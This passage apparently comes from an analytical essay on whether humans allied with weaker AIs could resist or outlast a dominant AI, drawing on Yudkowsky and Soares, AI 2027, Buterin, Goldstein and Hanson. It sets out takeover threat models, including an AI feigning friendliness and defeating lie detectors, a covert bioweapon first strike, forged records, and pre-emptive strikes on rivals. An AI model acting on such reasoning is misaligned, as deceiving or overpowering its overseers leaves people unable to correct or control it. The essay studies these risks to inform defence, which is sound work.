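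The chimpanzee comparison also exaggerates the problem. Chimpanzees can't read our plans or copy our inventions, whereas people could study what an AI had built and ask weaker AIs to explain it. Much of our power over chimpanzees also comes from our numbers and from knowledge passed down by earlier generations. A person alone in the forest without tools could not defeat a group of them. But human brains are only about three times as large as theirs, and nobody could have predicted from that ratio that humans would walk on the Moon. Kraus suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may expect AI to cross a similar threshold, but he thinks this is far from certain.

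An AI would need an extreme lead to defeat a coalition in this way. The cavalry in the comparison are nearly two centuries behind their enemy. An army only six months behind would know about aircraft and would probably have its own.

### Striking before the coalition exists

A much smaller lead may be enough if the AI attacks before its opponents have organised. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in a computer chip work far faster than neurons. It could also copy itself within minutes. In the scenario *AI 2027*, copies of an AI think at 2,400 times human speed. If governments took thirty days to agree on a joint response, each copy would have the equivalent of 197 years to plan.

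An AI would gain most from its speed in hacking, forging messages and moving money, and least in building things, because thinking faster doesn't make concrete set faster. It could avoid many construction delays by building what it needed before anyone saw it as an enemy. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels. It then releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the major cities, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill most of the rest. No coalition forms because people don't know they are under attack until the war is nearly over.

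Human armies have won in a similar way with only a modest advantage. In June 1967 Egypt, Jordan and Syria together had more soldiers, tanks and aircraft than Israel, and Egypt had defence pacts with both Jordan and Syria. Israeli planes destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in about three hours and attacked the Jordanian and Syrian air forces later that day. Israel won the war in six days. Its pilots were better trained, but that gap was far smaller than the one between people and chimpanzees.

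A coalition can do a lot about this danger in advance. After the war, Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft. A coalition against an AI could keep spare equipment off the network and agree beforehand on what each member will do if the others suddenly stop answering.

### Waiting until resistance is useless

An AI that is too weak to win could pretend to be friendly until it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink. Its makers train it to keep users talking but accidentally give it a much stranger goal. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, Mink claims to want good conversations with people while its makers can still change it, and it tries to defeat any lie detector they use. Once it becomes superintelligent, it pursues its real goal and crushes anyone in the way.

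Mink might not know that it was lying. Someone who has never heard of opioids will honestly say that she wants ordinary things, but she may become addicted if she tries heroin. If an AI's goals could change in this way as it gained new options, there might be no secret plan for a coalition to discover.

Pretending to be friendly takes much less ability than conquering the world, so an AI could pretend while it grows stronger. But it gains by waiting only if it grows faster than its opponents. If their strength doubles as often as the AI's, it will be no better placed in a year, and it will have risked being found out all that time. Even a 3 per cent risk each month adds up to about 31 per cent over twelve months. Its makers might also replace it with a newer model while it waits.

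The AI could gain an advantage over the others if people trusted it and gave it more and more power, as happens in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo explains that the company and the government decide in late 2027 that their AIs are safe, and everything they see afterwards seems to confirm it. People are pleased with how capable these AIs are, so the AIs only have to hide what they want.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, whose makers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and when it starts a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds much of this very hard to believe in a world where AIs can already do what Sable does. He is probably right that somebody would suspect an AI. But that person would also have to convince enough other people, and a trusted AI could argue against the claim.

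### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead in time can mean a small or a huge lead in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead is then *R* times as capable as a follower, where

*R* = 2^(*L*/*D*).

If the leader is six months ahead and capability doubles every four months, the lead is one and a half doublings, so *R* is about 2.8. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is six doublings, and *R* is 64. The table gives *R* for several leads.

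| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 14 months | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

If strengths add, it takes *R* equal followers to match a leader who is *R* times as capable as each of them. Three followers can therefore beat a leader who is 2.8 times as capable, but it takes 64 to match one who is 64 times as capable. If the contest followed Lanchester's square law instead, eight followers would match the more capable leader.

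If the best single effort decides the contest, no number of followers is enough. Suppose each side needs a program that can keep the other out of its computers, and the better program wins. The leader's program has a quality of 2.8 and every follower's has a quality of 1. Whether there are three followers or a million, their best program still has a quality of 1. Luck may help a little, because a larger group has more chances of an unusually good result, but it won't help with a problem that is beyond all of them.

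If two AI projects both keep doubling their capability every four months, a leader that is 2.8 times as capable today will still be 2.8 times as capable next year. The ratio grows only if the leader speeds up first. Amadori and colleagues explain why many people expect this to happen. Once AIs can do most of the work of AI research, the number and talent of human researchers no longer limit progress, and the first project to reach that point extends its lead. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive.

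Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides' capabilities double every four months. The leader's AIs then take over its research, and its capabilities begin to double every month. The follower reaches the same point six months later and speeds up in the same way.

| Months since the leader sped up | How many times as capable the leader is |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 |
| 6 | 64 |
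| 12 | 64 |

The follower can always do what the leader could do six months earlier, so the gap in months stays constant while the ratio between them rises from 2.8 to 64.

The ratio then stays at 64 unless the leader speeds up again. The gap therefore keeps growing only if the leader keeps accelerating, and computers may be too scarce for that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, which is much slower than once a month. AIs might design better chips and speed up their production, as people who expect a runaway lead argue, but chip factories take years to build.

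Followers can also catch up by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff. The leader can try to prevent this, and may be able to stay ahead without faster research. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies buy their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. A coalition might then have no followers left to recruit.

### How large the gap is now

The best public figures compare the leading AIs with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A coalition could use these models even if the leading companies refused to help it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and May 2026. The average lag had been three months from 2023 to October 2025. For the four-month figure, an open-weight model counts as level with an older closed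 model if the difference between their scores could be due to chance. The lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher.

More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put two new open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind the leaders on 3 December 2026. The lag seems to be longer in computer security, which would matter a great deal in a conflict with an AI. It was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. After testing a model released in June, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the lag ranging from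 four to fourteen months.

No model has led Epoch AI's index for long since OpenAI's GPT-4, which was at the top for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders after it, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks, with a maximum of 98 days. But these figures make the race look a little closer than it is. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it could be due to chance, and the new leader sometimes comes from the same company as the old one, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini.

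Different models were still taking the lead late in 2026. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with a score of 166, had come closer to the top than any Google model since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight points between Argon and Fable 5.2 equal about seven months of progress at that rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that, on a different index, Fable 5.2 took first place from another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

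These numbers are mildly reassuring. If capability doubled every four months, a lag of four to seven months would make the leader 2 to 3.4 times as capable as the best model that everyone can use, which is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why test scores don't measure power

The index shows which AI does better on tests and roughly when others will catch up. But an AI that scores 174 is not 5 per cent more powerful than one that scores 166, and nobody knows how many extra points it would take to win a war.

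The real gap is probably larger than the published one. The tests also leave out some of the strongest models, because companies don't always release them. OpenAI, for example, offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security customers it has approved. In testing, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for public tests.

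Power also depends on resources, which are much less evenly spread than test scores. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese model that is seven months behind may therefore run on a seventh as many computers. A dominant AI would also need money, machinery and people who do what it asks. An AI with only a small lead on every test could still be dominant if it controlled most of the data centres.

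But a weaker model can be more dangerous than you would expect from its score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Barry found to be six to seven months behind. Firefox's developers had published fixes to the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Both a coalition and its enemies could do real damage with models like this one.

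### Protection from the second-best AI

If a dominant AI stays a few months ahead, weaker agents may not have to match it to survive. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is the most detailed argument for this view. In the scenario, the leading AI quickly gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today. Buterin points out that this is inconsistent with the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can at least install sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings.

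Buterin applies this to a biological attack. A disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick tests that tell people when to stay at home by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. These defences would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would end.

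He makes a similar argument about computer security. A superintelligent bug-finder would help an attacker if nobody else had one, but if software developers have one too, they can find the bugs before they release the program. He also wants each person to have a loyal AI that protects them from persuasion by checking what others tell them. It could do this even if it were slightly less clever than the persuader, because the person would no longer face the persuader alone.

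Buterin thinks these defences might deter an AI that is already in a strong position, even if they only create a good chance that an attack would partly fail. Suppose an AI expects to get 60 per cent of what it wants by leaving people alone, everything if it attacks and wins, and nothing if it attacks and loses. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. Defences that cut that chance from 95 to 50 per cent would therefore deter it, even though they would fail half the time if it attacked. They would do much less to deter an AI that expected its owners to delete it next month, because it would have little to lose.

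Buterin names three conditions for defence against a dominant AI to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and the AI must not control all of them. The AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead, so he wants the technology to spread and opposes a race to build one supreme, well-behaved AI.

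The critics mostly doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs, and why nobody had built one beforehand. It's a good question, because such a tool would be much easier to make than most of what Buterin proposes. Kokotajlo thought no trustworthy AI would be close enough behind the leader to protect people from persuasion. In his scenario, the nearest rival is Chinese and also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. Another commenter suggested that the dominant AI could design a virus that gets through the filters it sells to everyone.

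### Plans that meet resistance

Kraus's more general objection to stories of AI takeover is that people can respond to takeover attempts. People could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes. It might not have been able to steal a copy of itself if its makers had protected their computers better, or to start a plague if biological laboratories had been more careful. Cheap AIs could read its messages for signs of a plot. Other AIs might also resist a takeover.

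The chance that an AI's plan works depends on how many steps it has. Kraus's summary of Sable's story has about eight steps before Sable launches space probes. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works only 43 per cent of the time. But a clever planner will try again, and with two independent attempts at each step, the figure rises to 92 per cent. The AI's chances therefore depend heavily on whether a failed attempt exposes the AI. A coalition that investigates small incidents prevents many of the second attempts.

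Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in an extinction scenario needs separate evidence. An AI's exceptional performance on a mental task, for example, doesn't show that it could spread a disaster worldwide. They point out that many scenarios rely on abilities that no AI has yet demonstrated. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why people in very different places and conditions would all fail to intervene, survive and adapt. This is a strong objection to confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker one to predictions that people will lose control, because a dominant AI wouldn't have to find every survivor to run the world.

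AI takeover is unproven, as Kraus says, and no safe experiment could prove it in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can learn little about an AI that could kill everyone by testing one weak enough to be safe, just as we can't be sure from tests on Earth that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus questions why the break between the two should be so sharp, since if AI improves gradually, people can learn from each generation and use it to make the next one safer. He also warns sceptics that it's too early to declare victory, because even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

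### Surviving an attack and winning the war

Kokotajlo thought events would probably be messier than his scenario, and he agreed that Buterin's conditions would prevent the AI from winning totally in one blow. But he denied that they would stop it from winning the war. Even if France's electricity and computer networks could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China, the world's two largest economies. In his view, the AI would have both more skill and more resources.

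The survivors' position also worsens over time if the AI grows faster than they do. Suppose the AI starts with ten times France's industrial output and doubles it every year, while France, with the help of a weaker AI, doubles its own every two years. After four years, the AI's output has grown 16 times and France's 4 times, so the AI has 40 times as much as France. France would be safer against any particular weapon than it is today, but it would still be falling further behind the AI.

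Finnveden looked for a way to keep the AI from controlling such a large army. Buterin had hoped that many separate local forces would provide security, but Finnveden doubted that police forces could stand up to a national military. He suggested that different companies' AIs could run different units within the military, though he still feared that the AIs might take over together. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build its forces without depending on one company's AIs. He didn't expect it to do so, because this would slow it down in a race with China, its leaders would already trust the AIs, and the AIs would lobby against it.

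Surviving a first strike can let the weaker side regain some of what it lost, as Egypt did. After losing most of its air force in one morning in 1967, Egypt rebuilt its forces with Soviet help and attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973. It didn't win that war either, but it did well enough to make Israel take it seriously, and by 1982 it had recovered nearly all of Sinai through a peace treaty. However, Egypt had a rich ally that Israel couldn't attack, and the survivors of a worldwide war with an AI would not. They would have to keep some leverage of their own, such as the ability to go on doing damage to the AI's factories that it would rather avoid.

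### What a gap of a few months allows

If the capability gap were as small as the present lag suggests, an AI would probably not have weapons that nobody else could understand. It would also be unlikely to outproduce everyone else unless it already controlled a large share of the world's computers and factories. Kokotajlo's point about France depends more on this control of industry than on the AI's intelligence. An AI that ran most of American and Chinese industry could win a long war even if the other side's AIs were nearly as clever.

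A surprise attack or a long deception could succeed even with a small gap, so a coalition has reason to prepare for both now. Much of this preparation, such as keeping spare equipment and reading AIs' messages, costs little compared with a war. It would also help defend against human attackers, which may make it easier to fund.

None of these preparations would be enough if AI research sped up so much that the same lag of a few months meant a hundredfold difference in capability. A coalition therefore has to watch how fast the leader is improving as well as how far ahead it is. It would have to slow the leader down or obtain its methods within the first month or two, while a few followers together could still match the leader.

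## What the weakest members can expect after a coalition wins

People who join weaker AIs in a coalition against a dominant AI may still lose, even if the coalition holds together and wins. Poland fought on the winning side throughout the Second World War, and about a sixth of its people died. The Soviet Union, by then also one of the Allies, kept the east of the country and controlled the government of the rest for more than forty years. People in a coalition with weaker AIs could likewise be killed in the fighting, or one of their allies could take the dominant AI's place.

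### The danger of the fighting itself

Some people hope that humanity could play AIs with conflicting goals against each other. Kaj Sotala (2016), a researcher who has written about AI risk, thought it far from obvious that humans would survive the crossfire. He thought superintelligent AIs were more likely to manipulate humans than the other way round. He also cited Bostrom's point that even simple programs interact in ways nobody expects. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped cause a plunge in American share prices, most of which was reversed within the hour. It might be just as hard to predict where a war between AIs would spread.

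In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why a war between AI and humans might be hard to limit. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that enemies often stop at obvious lines, such as a river, a border or the use of nuclear weapons, without agreeing to do so. These lines work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities because it wants the enemy to spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, and a biological weapon wouldn't make it ill.

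In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side that expects its enemy to hold back with probability *r* gets 0.4*r* on average by holding back, and 0.3*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) by fighting without limits. Holding back is better only if *r* is more than one half. Two strangers with no history of restraint and no obvious place to stop could easily put *r* below one half.

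Goldstein writes about humans fighting AIs. In a war with AIs on both sides, the AIs might well agree on limits, because each has data centres to lose. Those limits would protect data centres, but not farmland or clean air unless one side needed living people. An AI allied with humans might also prefer a quick plan that kills many people to a slow one in which it loses computers. Humans would need a say in which weapons their allies used.

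In a draft paper on the "polarity problem" (whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several), Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs. They still tentatively think that several would be safer. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single AI will probably be unfriendly, but about a tenth of a large group will probably be friendly. They add that humans might have some influence even among unfriendly AIs, much as small states do in international coalitions.

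The influence of members who are friendly to the weakest would depend on whether the rest of the coalition needs them. If only a tenth of the coalition is friendly, it would be little help when the other nine tenths can divide up the world without it.

### When a small member is needed

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure how much a coalition needs each member. If the members join one at a time in a given order, the one that turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal for that order. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

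Suppose a dominant AI has a strength of 10. Two allied AIs, A and B, with a strength of 5 each, and humans, with a strength of 1, oppose it. A coalition needs a combined strength of more than 10 to win. A and B together have only 10, and either of them with the humans has 6, so the coalition needs all three. They can join in six different orders, and the last to join is always pivotal. Each member comes last in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3, even though the humans have only a fifth of either ally's strength.

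If A grows to 6, A and B have 11 between them and can win without help. Whichever of the two arrives later is pivotal, so each has an index of 1/2 and the humans have 0. The humans have lost all their influence because an ally grew stronger, even though their own strength hasn't changed.

Something like this happened to Luxembourg when the European Economic Community began in 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Many decisions required 12 of the 17 votes. Since all the other countries had an even number of votes, any group that fell short of 12 without Luxembourg had at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote couldn't bring it to 12. Luxembourg's voting power index on those decisions was therefore 0 until the rules changed in 1973. Luxembourg still did very well. Other decisions required unanimity,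 and its neighbours had no wish to rob it. A member with no voting power can be safe, but it has to rely on rules or goodwill.

The index also assumes that everyone knows the strengths exactly. Real allies wouldn't, and their doubt about who is necessary helps the weakest members. If A and B thought there was a 20 per cent chance that they would fall just short, they might give the humans something to join as insurance.

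### If the dominant AI can bid too

In these examples the dominant AI fights but doesn't recruit. If it can bid for allies, there are four players with a total strength of 21, and the stronger side wins. The dominant AI then needs only one partner. Even the humans would be enough, because they would give its side a strength of 11 against 10. Its opponents can win only if all three stay together. The four players can join a coalition in 24 possible orders. The dominant AI is pivotal in the 12 in which it joins second or third, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 1/2, and each of the other three has 1/6.

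However these four agree to divide the gains, some group that could win by itself would do better by breaking the agreement. Suppose victory is worth 60 units and the three weaker members agree to take 20 each. The dominant AI can offer A 25 units and keep 35. That would leave B and the humans with nothing, so they might offer A 30 to come back, which would leave them 15 each. The dominant AI can then offer the humans 20 instead of 15.

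The humans' index of 1/6 overstates what they can expect, because it is based on the assumption that the winners keep their promises. Humans who joined the dominant AI would afterwards have a strength of 1 against its 10 and no way to make it keep its promises to them.

But the dominant AI's ability to recruit can also help the humans a little. When A has grown to 6, A and B beat the dominant AI by 11 to 10, but if the humans joined the dominant AI, the two sides would tie at 11. A and B therefore have a reason to keep the humans at least neutral, and the humans' index is 1/12 instead of 0. If A grows to 7, A and B win even if the humans join the dominant AI, so the humans' index falls to 0.

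### Who is strongest after the victory

Once the dominant AI is gone, only the allies' strengths matter. If AIs A and B still have a strength of 5 each and the humans have 1, any two of them outweigh the third, so each AI needs the humans to beat the other. The table shows the humans' index before and after the victory as A grows stronger, with B fixed at 5 and the humans at 1. A tie doesn't count as a win.

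| A's strength | During the war, if the dominant AI can't recruit | During the war, if it can | After the victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, A is stronger than B and the humans together. It has become the new dominant AI.

A could also become stronger than all the other members combined without improving, by taking the loser's computers. Suppose A has 5 units of strength, the other members have 6 in total, and the defeated AI's computers are worth 10. If A seizes computers worth 6 units, it has 11, and the others have 10 even if they get the rest. So the coalition should settle who gets the computers before it wins, while A still needs the others.

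Tlaxcala, the Mexican confederation that helped Cortés, gained some privileges in return. In 1535 the Spanish king promised never to hand the province over to a private lord, and its nobles could ride horses and carry Spanish weapons. But Tlaxcala had to send maize to the Crown every year, although its leaders said Cortés had promised freedom from tribute, and epidemics killed most of its people. The Crown had a reason to respect Tlaxcala's privileges because it still needed Tlaxcalans to fight and settle on its northern frontier, but an AI might have no such need for its former allies.

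Humans can hold the balance only as long as there are two AIs to hold it between. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI can eliminate a rival if

attack time < defence time + lag,

where the lag is how far the rival's development is behind the attacker's. Suppose A needs six weeks to prepare an attack, while B is three weeks behind and needs four weeks to build its defences. The attack succeeds, because six is less than seven. If the humans helped B to finish its defences two weeks sooner, the attack would fail. That would be a good use of a strength of 1. The model is crude, since it treats a finished defence as proof against every later attack, but it suggests that humans should help whichever ally is behind, even if they like the other one better.

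### Why promises weaken as power shifts

Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would keep promises never to exploit a position of power over each other. He starts from a standard model in which two sides can divide some resources peacefully or fight over all of them. Because war destroys some of the resources, there is always a division that both sides prefer to war, as long as they agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep to the division.

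Suppose humans and their former AI ally share one unit of resources each year. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of each year's resources from then on, and the winner takes the rest. If each side is equally likely to win, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units a year from war. Both are therefore better off with any peaceful division that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6 units a year.

But suppose the AI is growing, and after the first year the humans' chance of winning will drop to 10 per cent. The AI could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 units a year from war, so it would never leave the humans more than 0.28. Even if it gave them everything in the first year and 0.28 in each of the other nine, they would get 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52 units. If they fight at once, they can expect 4. So the humans have a reason to attack before their chances drop, although the war wastes a fifth of everything.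 The AI can foresee this and may attack first.

Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to give the humans half every year, but after the first year it would have no reason to comply. In Mohseni's model, the same problem leads people to halt AI development.

Goldstein expects especially large shifts of power with AI. More data and computing power make AIs more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may start to improve themselves. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to let people install an off switch immediately becomes weaker. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can bargain for more. Gradual change is less dangerous because the two sides can keep adjusting their terms.

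Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capability and promoting trade. He also suggests bringing AIs into democratic institutions, and even giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. A cap would do the most to solve the problem in the example, but someone would have to enforce it on the humans' own ally. Goldstein also limits his argument to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. If humans couldn't do an AI much harm, it would have little reason to bargain with them, just as people don't bargain with ants.

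### Living under the AIs' law

Humans who could no longer defend a bargain might still be safe under a law that AIs enforced for their own reasons. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among robots far more capable than humans to retiring in another country. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much care whether the locals share his values, as long as they respect his property. AIs with different goals would need some way to settle property disputes among themselves. If they applied the same law to humans, Hanson thinks, people could live comfortably on what they owned, because the world would be so rich that even modest savings would buy a lot.

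The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines why AIs with no sympathy for humans would keep them under the law's protection. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone others try to rob. A member who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone he approaches may report him. Members also have to consider that once a majority has robbed one group, it will find it easier to rob another.

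Suppose each of ten AIs would gain 1 by helping to loot the humans. If an AI thinks helping would raise its own chance of being the next victim by 10 percentage points, and being a victim would lose it 20, its expected loss is 2 and it should refuse. But if all the AIs see the difference between humans and AIs as a natural place to stop looting, the chance might rise by only 2 points. The expected loss would then be 0.4, so the AI would expect a net gain from helping.

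*Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against drawing a clear line between humans and AIs. It favors a wide variety of AIs and human–machine combinations, with plenty of trade and friendship between them and one set of laws for everyone. It concedes that law can't restrain an AI stronger than all the others combined. The argument works best when there are many AIs of similar strength. It then holds even if humans are very weak, as long as the AIs still fear each other.

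Salib and Goldstein would put AIs under the private law that people and companies already use, so that humans and AIs could make billions of small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug. Each bargain would make both sides a little richer, and a war would end them all. They don't expect a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other to work, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Property would also give AIs something that a court could take away. A fine would do little to deter an AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway.

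Trade protects humans only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, as Noah Smith does, and think that advantage could last a very long time. An AI short of chips may hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy, which people do need, would rather take the world's power supply and leave humans to "starve in the dark". So the protection could depend on which resource runs out first.

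They would also refuse AIs any right to improve themselves, reproduce or have privacy, because these could shift power suddenly or hide it. Those limits make sense for safety, but they draw the kind of line between humans and AIs that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues against. Treating AIs as a separate class in law gives them an obvious group to join if they ever decide to replace that law.

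Even a law that AIs obeyed perfectly would protect some people much better than others. In another essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson grants that richer neighbours can outbid you for things in short supply, such as a house with a sea view. People who owned land or shares might do very well as prices rose, but those who owned nothing would get little from a law against theft and might not be able to afford food if AIs wanted the farmland. A coalition that relied on such a law would have to give everyone some property first, perhaps a share in the defeated AI's data centres.

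### How colonial powers treated outsiders

A common reply to Hanson is that strong parties can obey a law among themselves without extending its protection to the weak. In 1846 Britain and the United States settled a dispute over the Pacific Northwest by extending their border along the 49th parallel. Both countries kept the agreement, which they had made without consulting any of the peoples who lived there. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877.

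Ruthenis made a similar point about rivals who exploit the weak together. Telling the Sioux to rely on the rules that governed relations between the great powers would have been terrible advice.

Hanson could answer that the colonial powers never applied the same law to everyone. In 1823, the US Supreme Court ruled that private citizens could not get a valid title to land by buying it from Native Americans, so Native owners could in effect sell only to the government, which could then set the price. This was a separate status of the kind that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about, so the history supports the case for a single law. But the Sioux didn't choose their separate status and couldn't have ended it by asking.

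Humans have one advantage that the Sioux lacked, because they are writing the law before the strong party arrives. AIs would start out under human law and would have to agree on a replacement before they could abandon it. Many rival AIs could find it difficult to agree, but a single AI that came out of the war stronger than everyone else could easily replace the law.

### Sparing the weak in case a stronger agent comes

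Even the strongest AI might not stay the strongest, which could give it a selfish reason to support a norm of sparing the weak. The Melians made the same argument to the Athenian envoys when they said that Athens should preserve the custom of treating people in danger fairly, because Athens might need that custom if it ever fell.

Whether the argument works depends on four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that some other agent will surpass the AI.
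- *v* is how much the AI gains if that agent spares it.
- *q* is how much the AI's own restraint raises the chance that the agent will spare it.
- *c* is the cost of restraint, such as the land and electricity it leaves to humans.

Restraint pays if

*p* × *q* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose the AI gives up 10 units of value by leaving humans alone, values its survival at 1,000 units, and has an even chance of falling behind. Restraint is then worthwhile if *q* is more than 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02, that is, if restraint raises the AI's chance of receiving mercy by more than two percentage points.

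An AI that spares humans may not be able to count on a stronger, later agent to spare it in return. The later agent will care about its own future, so the AI's treatment of humans will matter only if still later agents will judge the later agent by whether it followed the norm of sparing only those who spared others. If every agent expects the others to follow this norm, the norm can sustain itself, and *q*, the probability that the later agent follows it, could be close to 1. If no agent expects this, *q* is 0 and none has a reason to begin. The AI can't settle the matter by negotiation, because the agent it wants to influence may not exist yet.

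The newcomer would also have to find out what the older AI had done, and the older AI could forge the record. Even with an accurate record, the newcomer would have to see the older AI's treatment of humans as comparable to its own treatment of the older AI. People rarely consider how a defeated king treated his horses when deciding how to treat him, and a newcomer might consider humans equally irrelevant. An AI that was certain nobody would surpass it would have no reason to show mercy. If the AI before it could foresee that, it would have no reason either, and so on back through every earlier AI. The norm therefore works only if every agent has some doubt about whether it is the last.

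The fate of Athens shows how small *q* can be. Twelve years after it destroyed Melos, Athens lost the war to Sparta. The historian Xenophon writes that the Athenians lay awake, expecting to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, saying that Athens had served Greece well against the Persians, and many historians think it also wanted a counterweight to Thebes. Sparta's reasons for sparing Athens were largely unrelated to how Athens had treated Melos.

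### Fear of being overtaken

An AI afraid of falling behind can also try to lower *p*. In the example, if restraint raises its chance of mercy by five percentage points, restraint is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 25. Suppose the AI instead attacks its most promising rival and cuts *p* from 0.5 to 0.4. If it expects no mercy once it falls behind, the attack is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, four times as much, before subtracting any losses from the attack. Fear of falling behind was supposed to make the AI merciful, but here it gives the AI a stronger reason to strike early. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival before it became more dangerous.

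Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find the same pressure in their model. A leading AI that leaves a rival alone risks letting the rival overtake and attack it. But the pressure weakens if the AI isn't sure it is ahead. An AI that might be second has to worry that a rival will attack first, so it has more reason to work on its defences. Having several rivals strengthens this effect, because an attacker has to defeat all of them.

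They therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about each other's capabilities. In his paper on war, Goldstein instead recommends measuring AI capabilities better, since wars often start when the two sides disagree about who would win. Better information prevents wars between parties that can make a bargain and keep it, but the model of rival AIs assumes that the AIs can't. A coalition would have to judge which situation it was in before deciding what to publish.

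Humans have particular reason to worry about an AI that fears being overtaken. They may be too weak to threaten it themselves, but if they still have data centres and researchers, they could build an AI that surpasses it. The safest policy for such an AI might be to spare the people and take their computers. People would then survive, but they could not build another ally if the AI later decided not to spare them.
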